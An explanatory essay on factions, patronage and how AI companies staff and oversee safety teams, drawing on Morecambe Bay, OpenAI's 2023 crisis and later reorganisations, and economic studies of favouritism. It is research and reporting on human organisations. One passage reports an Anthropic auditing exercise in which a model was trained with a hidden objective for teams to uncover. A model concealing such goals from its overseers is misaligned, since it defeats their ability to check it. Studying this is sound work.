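The maternity unit at Furness General Hospital, in north-west England, is a hard test of the definition. *The Report of the Morecambe Bay Investigation* (Kirkup, 2015) examined care there between 2004 and 2013. Kirkup's panel interviewed 118 people and found 20 serious failures of care, associated with the deaths of three mothers and 16 babies. The panel would have expected different care to save one of the mothers and 11 of the babies.

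At Furness, midwives, obstetricians and paediatricians worked together badly, in what one witness called a "them and us" culture. A small number of dominant midwives pursued natural childbirth so zealously that they sometimes put women at risk, and some midwives kept doctors away from women in labour. Professional differences need not harm cooperation. Zhang and Chen found that faultlines based on visible, work-related traits tended to improve it. But the division between midwives and doctors at Furness partly matched a difference in beliefs about how women should give birth, which is closer to a deep-level faultline.

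Kirkup reported that the midwives described themselves as "the musketeers". The nickname is weak evidence of a faction, because the source he cites for it is a single email that the unit's maternity risk manager sent in April 2009. Off-duty midwives also dropped in to chat, but this doesn't prove much either, since friends do the same.

Their response to the death of Joshua Titcombe is much stronger evidence. He died in 2008 from an infection that staff had missed for almost 24 hours. A low temperature is a basic sign of infection in a newborn baby, and one midwife told the hospital's internal investigation that she knew it called for a medical assessment. At first the midwives said his temperature had not been significantly low. After they accepted his parents' account that it was, every midwife involved said none of them had known what a low temperature meant. Before the inquest, the risk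 manager wrote what Kirkup called "model answers" to likely questions and sent them to all the midwives due to give evidence. The coroner noticed how similar their accounts were.

By 2009, a lasting group was coordinating to influence an official finding, which fits the definition of a faction. It is less clear that the midwives were a faction before that. They had friendships and a shared doctrine, but Kirkup's findings on the unit don't describe them bargaining together for posts or money. He also attributed the failures of care to poor skills and bad working relationships as well as to solidarity.

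The risk manager's position made the group far more powerful. She was also a senior midwife and a supervisor of midwives, and she represented staff who got into difficulty. She was central to deciding whether and how to investigate an incident, and often made that decision alone. Supervisors of midwives were supposed to provide a further check, but their investigations often fell to the same small group. A complaint about the unit could take several routes and still end up with the same few people, as the Columbia engineers' requests for images did.

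Doctors did raise at least one warning. In October 2008 the obstetrician Prabas Misra wrote to the clinical director, copying in the medical director, to compare a recent stillbirth with a death in 2004 and predict further tragedies unless somebody acted. He got no reply, and staff preparing for the inquest found his letter in the clinical records eight months later. The midwives' loyalty to one another can't explain the whole disaster, because Kirkup also criticised obstetricians who had seen dangerous practice and failed to challenge it.

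### A safety team that lobbies for delay

If Ardley's testers ask for a two-month delay because they haven't finished testing the software, they are a department doing its work. They become a faction if they have also agreed with friends in the legal department to push together for a delay at every launch, and the two groups support each other's candidates for senior posts. This is true even if every delay they ask for is justified, because the definition depends only on how people act.

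Whether the testers are right matters a great deal to the patients, and the company should delay a dangerous product whoever objects to it. However, factional habits can make a correct objection easier to dismiss. Suppose ten of 100 launches are dangerous. If the testers object to those ten and to ten safe ones, half of their objections are right, and a sensible manager will take each one seriously. If they object to the ten dangerous launches and to 80 safe ones, only one objection in nine is right. They catch every dangerous launch in both cases, but in the second the manager learns very little from their objections.

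The testers could argue that they have to organise. The sales staff bring in the revenue and already have the chief executive's attention, so they can win without organising, while testers who refuse to look for allies may lose every time. This is a good reason to organise, but it doesn't justify slanting the evidence. The testers can lobby as hard as they like and remain credible if they say beforehand which test results would satisfy them, and then publish all the results, including those that favour a launch. The midwives' coordinated answers, by contrast, made it harder for the coroner to find out what had happened.

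### OpenAI's camps

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the company's competing camps "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff. OpenAI had been a non-profit laboratory until that year, when it created a for-profit arm and took a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft. Altman's use of the word shows that he saw a division, but not that the people on either side were acting together.

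Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and several other colleagues. Goldman and The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* both attributed the split to concerns about safety. Amodei gave a slightly different emphasis in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that it was unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. The founders must have coordinated their departure, but this is weak evidence that they had worked as a bloc to win posts or decisions inside OpenAI.

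The divisions probably deepened after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Goldman reported that hundreds of new employees joined, often from product, sales and marketing, while many of the earlier staff came from AI research or safety. Employees who arrived at about the same time therefore tended to have similar occupations and reasons for joining. Lau and Murnighan call this kind of overlap a strong faultline.

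### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Within three days most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever. Altman returned within the week, and of the four directors who had removed him only D'Angelo kept his seat.

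Toner gave the former board's account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had for years withheld or misrepresented information to the directors, including about the company's safety processes. According to her, the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he tried to turn other directors against her after she co-wrote a paper he disliked.

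The new board relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which held dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the earlier directors had broken down. It found that the directors had acted within their powers but hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and it concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman said that he had believed one of the former directors was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled the matter with more grace.

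This review deserves some weight because the lawyers examined many documents, but its overseers were two directors who had joined the board as part of the deal that restored Altman. OpenAI released only the summary, so readers can't check how the lawyers treated Toner's specific claims.

In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He said that most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of her claims with the people concerned. He also said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Sutskever was under oath, but he was describing events from two years earlier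 in which he had been a leading participant.

If Sutskever's testimony is accurate, Murati acted as a broker, since much of what the directors read about the executives' quarrels came through her. His decision to wait also shows that he was considering who was loyal to whom, as a member of a faction would. But the four directors look more like a temporary coalition than a faction, since little public evidence shows them acting together on anything else and they split within days.

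The staff who signed the letter were also a temporary coalition, though a very large one. They had one demand and no reason to stay united once they had won it. Some were loyal to Altman, and others presumably feared that the company would collapse. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. It may also have been awkward to refuse when nearly all their colleagues had signed. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what staff thought about safety. Goldman said that OpenAI had marched "in lockstep" that November, but by the following May she thought it might be on the brink of civil war.

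Toner's main complaint in the crisis was about honesty, and the law firm also treated the dispute as one about trust. Murati, who oversaw OpenAI's products as well as its research, supplied much of the evidence against Altman and then supported his return. These facts fit poorly with the common description of the crisis as a fight between a safety faction and a commercial one.

The departures of 2024 show the line between the camps more clearly. Sutskever resigned in May, followed by Jan Leike, his co-leader on the Superalignment team, who wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Altman later told the New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't really fit much traditional AI safety work, The Decoder reported in April 2026. But most employees seemed content, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* in June 2024, and Goldman noted that dozens of people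 were still working on safety.

The critics did not form a single side either. When the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger left that May, she warned that technology companies can weaken people who raise concerns by dividing them. She thought OpenAI's safety, ethics and governance staff had too little unity, which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint about factions.

### Rival AI groups at Meta

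Companies can develop rival camps without any dispute about safety. *The Information* reported in 2023 that the researchers who built Llama, Meta's family of language models, had fought with another Meta research team over computing power. Several left partly as a result, according to the report. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, whom he had recruited from the data company Scale AI. That October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, its older research laboratory, but spared the new team of highly paid recruits. Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR, announced in November that he was leaving.

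What outsiders know about these groups mostly fits competing departments rather than factions. Meta created them, and each wanted chips and staff for its own projects. March would have expected this competition, and he would probably have recognised Zuckerberg as the executive who brokers between them. The comparison suggests that a quarrel between a safety team and a product team at OpenAI may partly be over chips, which the two would have quarrelled about even if they agreed about the dangers of AI.

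### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them more likely to stay and complain. Exit and voice can support each other, because managers listen more carefully to people who could plausibly leave. OpenAI's staff letter worked this way. Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who signed, so their threat to leave was believable, and the staff got what they wanted without leaving.

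Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so departures can also deprive an organisation of the critics it most needs. Suppose an AI company has 100 employees, 30 of whom are cautious about releasing models. Each year 20% of the cautious employees and 10% of the others leave, and the company hires nobody. After three years, 30 × 0.8³, or about 15, cautious employees remain, along with 70 × 0.9³, or about 51, of the others. The cautious share of the staff has fallen from 30% to 23%.

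In this example, the number of cautious staff has halved without a purge and without anyone having to change their mind. Their share has fallen by less than one might expect, because the others are leaving too, but the drop in their number may matter more if they were the ones running the tests.

Hiring can change the balance much faster. Suppose the company grows to 200 people over the same three years, and only one in ten new hires is cautious. If all the new staff arrive at the end of the period, the cautious share falls to about 14%. Even if cautious employees had left no faster than anyone else, the share would have fallen to about 17%. In a company growing this quickly, most of the change comes from hiring, although resignations get more press coverage.

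Real departures can be much quicker than in the example. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former OpenAI researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff working on artificial general intelligence safety had left by August 2024. The figure comes from him alone and doesn't show why people left, and some may have had better offers.

People who leave a company can still object to its decisions from outside. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, publicly accused the company of "rewriting history" about its cautious release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that a new company post on safety subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Having left, he could put that argument to the public and to rival companies but not in OpenAI's meetings about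 its next release.

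## Patronage and promotion

Promotions determine who runs a company, and whoever judges the candidates may be tempted to choose a friend or an ally. Economists have measured the effects of such favouritism in a navy, a colonial service, a bank and several other organisations, though apparently not in an AI company. It usually did harm, but it seems to have helped in the navy.

### Patronage, mentoring and ordinary judgement

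Patronage rewards personal loyalty, as when the head of product at the hypothetical Ardley gave a job to a man who had taken his side in a quarrel. Several ordinary practices can look the same from outside. A mentor gives a junior colleague time and advice, which make her better at her job whichever side she takes in a quarrel. An employee who refers a friend for a vacancy passes on information but leaves the decision to somebody else. A manager may promote the engineer he trusts most because he has watched her work for three years. Any of these can turn into patronage, since the mentor may also sit on the promotion committee, and the manager may trust the engineer mainly because she never contradicts him. A useful test is whether she would still have got the post for the same work if she had opposed him the year before, though outsiders can rarely tell and the manager may not know himself.

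Favouritism is a wider term than patronage. A manager who promotes people because he enjoys their company shows favouritism even if he expects nothing in return. Some economists use "patronage" more broadly, for any appointment an official makes at his own discretion. Their data on family trees, schools and party ties show who had a connection, but rarely whether anyone was repaying a favour.

### Why patronage should lower competence

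The case against patronage starts from the difficulty of measuring work. Prendergast and Topel (1996) pointed out in *Favoritism in Organizations* that firms rarely have objective measures of performance, so they rely on supervisors' judgement. Supervisors also care about other things, such as whether they like someone and whether that person will support them. If loyal people are no abler than anyone else, a supervisor who gives weight to loyalty will sometimes pass over the best candidate. The appointee may then work less hard, knowing that loyalty protects him.

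Few people would dispute that work is hard to measure or that supervisors have favourites. The claim that loyalty is unrelated to ability is easier to dispute, because a loyal deputy may carry out instructions faithfully when nobody is watching. That is a kind of competence, and a superior who can't observe his staff has good reason to want it.

In "Dictators and Their Viziers", the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued that loyalty and ability can also conflict. In their model, a dictator chooses a deputy who may later have the chance to join a plot against him. A mediocre deputy is safer to employ because, unlike a competent one, he can't tell which plotters are likely to win and so when treason would benefit him. Weak dictators have the most to fear from plots, so they sacrifice the most competence for loyalty.

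Gehlbach, a political scientist, calls this the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of its two creators called it a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. It fits companies only loosely. A well-informed deputy can help a board to dismiss a chief executive, as Ilya Sutskever did at OpenAI in 2023, but a clever test lead poses much less threat to the manager who chose them.

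Firms can limit favouritism by taking decisions away from supervisors. In a 1993 version of their paper, Prendergast and Topel showed why a firm might make pay less sensitive to performance, attach wages to jobs and hand out rewards by bureaucratic rules. But a rule that promotes by length of service prevents a manager from choosing a brilliant engineer who arrived last year as well as from choosing a friend. Checking supervisors' decisions isn't an easy alternative, because it tends to create "yes men", who report whatever they think the checker believes. Supervisors also want authority over their subordinates, so a firm has to weigh giving them that authority against the damage favouritism does.

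### Four friends or twenty candidates

Patrons can reply that they know their own people far better than any selection panel could. A simple calculation shows when this is a good argument.

Suppose that ability follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. (About one person in six is more than one standard deviation above it.) The best of four people is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. Ardley's head of product has four friends who want the job, and he knows exactly how good each of them is. He could instead consider 20 candidates and pick whoever scores highest on interviews and past results. If these scores have a correlation of $r$ with ability, the winner's ability will on average be $1.87r$. The wider search therefore does better only when

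$$1.87r > 1.03, \quad \text{or} \quad r > 0.55$$

| Correlation between scores and ability | Average ability of the best scorer among 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0.55 | 1.03 |
| 0.7 | 1.31 |
| 1.0 | 1.87 |

A correlation of 0.55 is a demanding standard for interviews and past results, so the patron's argument is a serious one. But it assumes that he judges his friends' ability perfectly and cares about nothing else. If his judgements correlate at 0.8 with their ability, the friend he rates highest is on average 0.82 above the mean, and the wider search wins when $r$ is above 0.44. If he judges ability perfectly but gives equal weight to loyalty, and the two are unrelated, that average falls to 0.73 and the threshold to 0.39. If he picks the most loyal friend, he can expect someone of average ability, and any test that works at all would do better.

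He can also combine the two methods. Suppose the 20 candidates include his four friends, and the other 16 candidates' scores correlate at 0.5 with their ability. He can discount the strangers' scores for their unreliability, compare them with what he knows about his friends, and take whoever looks best. His choice will then average about 1.26, compared with 1.03 if he considers only his friends and 0.93 if he uses only the scores for everyone. His knowledge of his friends is therefore a good reason to listen to him, but it doesn't justify ignoring the other candidates.

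### British colonial governors

The harm is clearest in the British Empire. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2017) followed 456 governors in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930 the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a minister in London, appointed them at his discretion. Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if they shared sufficiently close ancestry, were both peers, had both gone to Eton, or had both studied at Oxford or Cambridge.

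Ministers lasted only about three years on average, and around a fifth of the governors gained or lost a connection when one minister replaced another. Xu could therefore compare the same governor with and without a probable friend in office. Comparing connected governors with unconnected ones would have been misleading, since men with high-ranking relatives might also have had better schooling.

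Governors earned about 10% more while they were connected to the minister. Salaries were attached to posts, so ministers must have raised their pay by moving them to better colonies, typically larger ones closer to London. Governors served fixed six-year terms, so Xu could compare the same governor in the same colony before and after the minister changed. Governors raised 4% less revenue a year while they were connected. They granted more tax exemptions, which went to the settler elite, according to Xu's summary in Microeconomic Insights, *The costs of public sector patronage*. They also invested less and were less likely to receive public honours.

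In 1930 a reform put the appointments under an independent civil service board, and the pay gap and the revenue gap disappeared. This is fairly strong evidence that the minister's discretion had caused both gaps. The Depression began at about the same time, but it lowered revenues for both connected and unconnected governors, so it could explain the result only if it affected the two groups differently.

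Xu never observed actual friendships, and two men who both went to Eton may have disliked each other, though this error probably makes the estimated effects too small. Revenue also measures performance by what London wanted from a governor. A governor who collected less was not necessarily worse for the people he ruled, although in this case the settler elite seem to have gained most.

### Naval captains

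Horatio Nelson, who became the most famous officer in the Royal Navy, owed his start to an uncle. He went to sea at 13 on his uncle's ship, his uncle presided over the board that examined him for lieutenant, and at 21 he commanded a 28-gun frigate. Voth and Xu (2019), in *Patronage for Productivity*, asked whether he was a lucky exception. They assembled records of 5,848 officers and 3,904 ships from 1690 to 1849, and used family trees to identify officers related to either of the two men at the top of the navy.

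Their model treats patronage as a contest between information and bias. An admiral sees an officer's record $g$, which depends partly on luck, and estimates his ability $a$ as

$$E[a \mid g] = \lambda g + (1-\lambda)\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average ability of the officer's group, and $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in records that comes from ability. The admiral knows his relatives well enough to discount luck completely, so for them $\lambda$ is 1. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 for strangers and $\mu$ is 0 for everyone. A relative with a record of 1.2 has an estimated ability of 1.2, while a stranger with a record of 2 has an estimated ability of only 1. A fair admiral promotes the relative, despite the stranger's better record. If the stranger's record is 3, his estimated ability rises to 1.5 and a fair admiral promotes him. But an admiral who values kinship at 0.5 adds that to his relative's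 1.2, which makes 1.7, and promotes the relative.

The promotion records suggest that admirals knew more about their relatives than about other officers. A good fighting record raised an officer's chance of promotion to captain, and raised it more if he was related to an admiral. Losing a ship also damaged a relative's prospects more than a stranger's. If admirals had only wanted to help their families, they would have been quicker to forgive relatives who lost ships.

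Officers promoted while a relative was in charge also did better after promotion, though their earlier fighting records were similar to those of the other officers. They captured or sank more enemy ships and fought in more actions, by a total of 0.126 such events a year, a large difference given the average of 0.177. It remained when Voth and Xu allowed for ship size and crew quality, and when the relative had already left office.

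The main comparison includes only 638 promoted officers, of whom about 100 had connections, so it calls for some caution. Better information may also not be the whole explanation. In a later paper, *Legacy on Deck*, Voth and Xu found that the sons of naval officers captured a third more enemy ships than other officers, even when their patron had died. Perhaps they had learned the trade at home, and a larger command gave them more opportunity to use what they knew.

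The navy still differed from the colonies. Xu found that governors performed worse in the same post when they had connections, and that patronage put governors in less suitable colonies, whereas naval officers performed better while they had a relative in power. One likely reason is that naval results were easier to observe. A captured ship was hard to dispute, and a captain who lost his own faced an automatic court martial, but a colonial minister had probably left office before anyone noticed a shortfall in a distant colony's customs duties. Admirals also needed to win. They promoted more on merit during major wars, and relatives made worse captains when they were promoted by the boards that favoured relatives most.

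### Party supporters in Brazil

Modern evidence from Brazil is closer to the colonial result. Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020), in *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, used records of every public employee in the country from 1997 to 2014 to study elections in which a handful of votes decided who controlled public jobs. The supporters of a narrow winner should closely resemble those of a narrow loser, so if many more of the winner's supporters get public jobs after the vote, the victory is probably the reason.

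Political connections strongly influenced who got work, both in offices and in front-line services, and led to the selection of less competent people. A mayor may know his supporters well, but mainly as campaigners, and how hard they campaigned may be a poor guide to how well they would run a clinic.

Other Brazilian evidence is less damning. Voth and Xu cite a 2017 study by Fernanda Brollo and colleagues, who also looked at close elections. As in the other study, the winning party hired more of its own members, but on average they were no less qualified than members of the opposition party.

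### Smoking breaks at a bank

Managers can also favour people without any exchange of loyalty. In *The Old Boys' Club*, Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2023) studied a large financial institution whose managers rotated between teams, so employees had little say in whether their next manager would be a man or a woman. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, an earlier version of the paper covered 14,736 employees of a commercial bank in Asia between 2015 and 2018.

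Men who moved from a female manager to a male one rose faster in the following years than men who moved to another female manager. Women's careers progressed similarly after either move. The American Economic Association notes that, conversely, men who lost a male manager ended up in lower pay grades. UCLA Anderson Review reports that promotion rates began to diverge only after the first year, which is about how long one might expect people to take to become friends.

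The friendships seem to have formed in ordinary ways, such as over a cigarette. Employees who spent more time face to face with their managers were promoted more often, and Cullen and Perez-Truglia estimated that this could explain a third of the gender gap in promotions at the bank. According to the abstract of the 2019 version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Old Boys' Club* (2019), differences in effort or output could not explain the men's advantage. This counts against the kinder explanation that managers learned more about the men they socialised with and recognised their talent.

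This doesn't prove patronage, because nothing suggests that the managers were rewarding loyalty or even knew they were favouring some employees. In one way that makes the result more worrying, because a company can't fix the problem by removing dishonest managers. Cullen and Perez-Truglia suggested standard requirements for promotion and having several managers make each decision, which would help only if those managers don't all belong to the same social circle.

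### Bonuses for managers

Paying managers for results can remove their reason to favour friends. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009), in *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, tested this on a British fruit farm, where managers organised the pickers' work. The managers first received fixed wages, and the researchers then added a bonus that depended on how much the workers picked.

When managers were paid fixed wages, they gave more help to workers with whom they had social ties, whatever those workers' ability. When they were paid bonuses, they focused on the most able workers, regardless of social ties. Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises such trials, reports that able workers without ties to a manager gained the most, while the productivity of less able friends fell. More social ties between managers and workers reduced the farm's average productivity under fixed wages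 but made no difference to it under bonuses.

This evidence is unusually good because the researchers changed the managers' pay themselves and could compare the same people before and after. However, the work was easy to measure, since fruit can be weighed. A bonus removes favouritism only by making a manager care a great deal about whatever the company measures. If Ardley paid its head of product a bonus for each launch, he would probably stop giving jobs to useless friends, but he might prefer a fast tester to a careful one.

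### Entrance exams and the Pendleton Act

Governments have tried to limit patronage with exams. In the nineteenth century, American politicians who won elections replaced federal employees with their own supporters. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced competitive exams for some of these jobs and protected the people who held them from political interference.

Aneja and Xu (2024), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, compared cities that came under the Act at different times, and found that the reform reduced the post office's delivery errors and raised its productivity. An earlier version of the paper put the number of cities at over 2,300. The gains were largest in election years, when the Act stopped politicians from replacing so many staff. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from keeping experienced postmen and clerks rather than from the exam.

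Customs offices did not improve as much. Moreira and Pérez (2024) found in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* that the Act brought in employees with better professional backgrounds and reduced turnover, but did not significantly improve the cost-effectiveness of collecting revenue. The law exempted posts below a certain salary, and districts responded by hiring more people into them. The share of staff in these posts nearly doubled, according to a research brief by the Cato Institute. The heads of the customs districts were also exempt, though Moreira and Pérez found some evidence that they affected performance.

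AI companies could easily repeat this mistake by testing junior engineers rigorously while senior managers continue to choose one another informally. The 1930 reform of colonial appointments seems to have worked better, and it covered the governors themselves.

### Political connections and workplace deaths in China

None of the evidence so far measures safety. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) comes closest. Fisman and Wang studied publicly traded industrial companies in China, and counted a company as politically connected if one of its top executives had held a high-level government post.

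From 2008 to 2013, politically connected companies in China had 0.084 workplace deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies, according to NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*. For a company with 10,000 employees, that is roughly one death every 14 months instead of one every four years. Some of the difference may reflect the kind of work the companies did. In Fisman and Wang's preferred estimate, the death rate at connected companies was two to three times the rate at other companies.

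Companies' connections did not seem to protect them much after a fatal accident. Their share prices fell, and well-connected executives tended to leave. This evidence, which the researchers called suggestive, points to companies using their connections beforehand to avoid costly safety measures.

This is only indirect evidence about patronage inside a company, because the ties were between executives and officials and probably weakened outside inspection. The figures do not show whether anyone at these companies promoted a friend, or whether a friend who ran a safety department was worse at it. Companies that were already dangerous may also have had more reason to hire former officials. At most, the study makes it plausible that personal ties between the people who create a risk and the people who check it can lead to deaths.

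### Promotion at AI companies

No public data appear to show how far personal ties affect promotion at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. AI companies do not seem to publish even their promotion rates. A study of the question would need the companies' records of who applied for each post, what they had achieved and who knew whom. Xu had the colonial records only because the Colonial Office filed them and archives kept them.

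Individual cases can't supply the missing evidence. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced Sutskever as chief scientist with Jakub Pachocki, who had reportedly resigned in protest on the night the board dismissed Sam Altman. The promotion could have been a reward for loyalty. But OpenAI also credited Pachocki with leading the development of GPT-4, its most important model up to then, and he was already its director of research, so he would have been a strong candidate under any chief executive. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether loyalty made any difference.

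Besides promoting people, managers at these companies can favour them by letting them hire more staff, giving them computing time or crediting them prominently on a result. OpenAI's Superalignment team and the researchers behind Meta's Llama models both had trouble over computing power, though there is no good evidence that patronage was the reason.

These favours can affect promotion even when the promotion committee is fair. Suppose two researchers are equally able, and any large experiment has a 10% chance of producing an impressive result. A friendly manager gives one enough computing time for eight experiments, while the other gets enough for three. The first then has a 57% chance of at least one impressive result, and the second 27%. A year later the committee compares their records and prefers the first. Voth and Xu had to rule out a similar effect in the navy, where admirals could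 have given their relatives better ships. Anyone doing the same for an AI company would need to know who had used which chips.

The problem is harder in safety work, because good work often leaves little to show. An engineer who makes training 10% faster can cite that figure when she applies for promotion. A tester who finds no dangerous capability in a model may have tested a safe model thoroughly or a dangerous one poorly. If records correlated with ability at 0.7 for training engineers but only 0.3 for testers, searching among the 20 candidates would produce a better appointment than choosing from the four friends for the engineering post, but a much worse one for the testing post.

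This gives managers a respectable reason to choose people they know for safety posts. The reason is weaker than it looks, because a friend can see that a tester is careful but usually can't see which dangers her tests have missed. A bad choice may also go unnoticed for years, as it could in a distant colony but not on a warship, so the navy's good experience with patronage is a poor guide for safety teams.

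Companies can make some safety work easier to judge by giving testers a problem whose answer is already known. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, so its failure was weak evidence about its members' skill. A manager who used such exercises to decide promotions would have to give every candidate the same access, including candidates the manager disliked.

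## Who staffs the safety teams and whom they answer to

A safety framework may require a company to test its models for dangerous capabilities, but it usually lets the company's leaders decide who runs the tests, whom that person reports to, how many staff and chips the team gets, and whether the team still exists next year. Leaders can therefore weaken a safety team they find inconvenient, or strengthen one, without changing the framework, and outsiders often can't tell which they have done.

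### Head, reporting line, resources and reorganisation

These four powers are formal, but written rules rarely cover how a leader should use them, so his friendships and grudges can affect his decisions. Suppose Ardley, the hypothetical hospital software company, requires the test lead's signature before every launch. If the head of product appoints someone who almost always signs, he never has to pressure anyone. The test lead also hires the testers, so one appointment can shape the team for years.

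The test lead needs the good opinion of whoever she reports to. If that is the head of product, the man whose launch she may have to stop also decides her pay rise. Reporting to the chief executive avoids that conflict, but he may have a dozen other people to see and only ten minutes a week for her.

Cuts in resources are harder to notice. Suppose a full test takes 400 hours of work and Ardley allows four weeks for it. Five testers working 35 hours a week have 700 hours, which leaves 300 to investigate odd results. If the head of product borrows two of them for an important customer, the other three have 420 hours. They can still complete the required test, but they have only 20 hours to investigate odd results.

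A reorganisation can change all of these at once. It can also remove a difficult manager from her post without dismissing her, and it breaks the personal ties through which her team heard about problems. But growing companies frequently reorganise for ordinary reasons, so it helps to check whether the safety team has been moved to a new manager more often than other teams.

### The Superalignment team's computing power

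OpenAI's best-known dispute over resources began with a pledge in *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023. The company dedicated 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the control of superhuman AI, and gave itself four years to solve the problem. The pledge was less generous than it sounded because it did not cover computing power secured later.

OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the amount would not grow with its supply. If it had secured 100 units by then, it was promising 20, which would be only 2% of the total if its supply later grew tenfold. It also had four years to deliver them. At an even pace, it would have delivered about four units by May 2024, when the team closed, but it could have delivered fewer and planned to catch up later. OpenAI dedicated the computing power to the problem, not to a single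 team, and expected "many teams" to contribute.

This wording gives OpenAI a possible defence, though not one that fits the reports very well. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised computing power. According to Quartz, which summarised that report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned. In a post quoted by The Blaze, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. In reply, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

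After the two leaders left, OpenAI moved the remaining members into its wider research teams. Fortune (2024) reported that less than ten days later, the company announced a new Safety and Security Committee of the board. Altman was one of the committee's four directors, and The Information noted that the new structure appeared to put more power directly under him. He had left the committee by September. OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that August that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about AI risks crucial.

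### New heads and a longer chain of command

OpenAI has changed its safety teams often since then:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI moves Aleksander Mądry, head of its Preparedness team, to work on AI reasoning |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigns, and OpenAI disbands his AGI Readiness team |
| Spring 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Mądry's successor, moves to a healthcare team |
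| February 2026 | OpenAI closes the Mission Alignment team after 16 months, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, becomes "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | Achiam resigns, OpenAI merges its safety and research teams, and Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, announces his departure |
| August 2026 | The *Financial Times* reports that Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, has left after less than a year |

The Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could contribute to catastrophes, changed leaders particularly often. OpenAI did not announce Mądry's or Candela's move at the time, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist. A former senior employee told the newsletter that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. OpenAI's spokesperson gave a more benign account of Candela's move, saying that he had worked closely on the new version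 of the safety framework, would probably stay involved and was excited about his new area. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, led the team for about five months. None of the three held the post for a full year, which is hardly long enough to see a major model through training and release.

Mission Alignment is a weaker example of a lost safety team. When Altman created Achiam's role in 2024, he described it as working across the company to get its parts and culture right for its mission, a much vaguer job than Superalignment's technical research. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI called the closure a routine reorganisation. The public record doesn't show whether Achiam's new title was an honour or a polite way to take his team away.

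The reporting line changed in 2026 too. Altman told staff that he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres, according to a report by The Information that appears in Ben's Bites' *Sam Altman told staff he has ceded oversight*. In July the safety teams came under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, an unsigned newsletter.

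PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing Wired, reports that Chen explained the change in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much more frequently and releasing them faster, which had made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. He told Wired that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, critics replied that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product.

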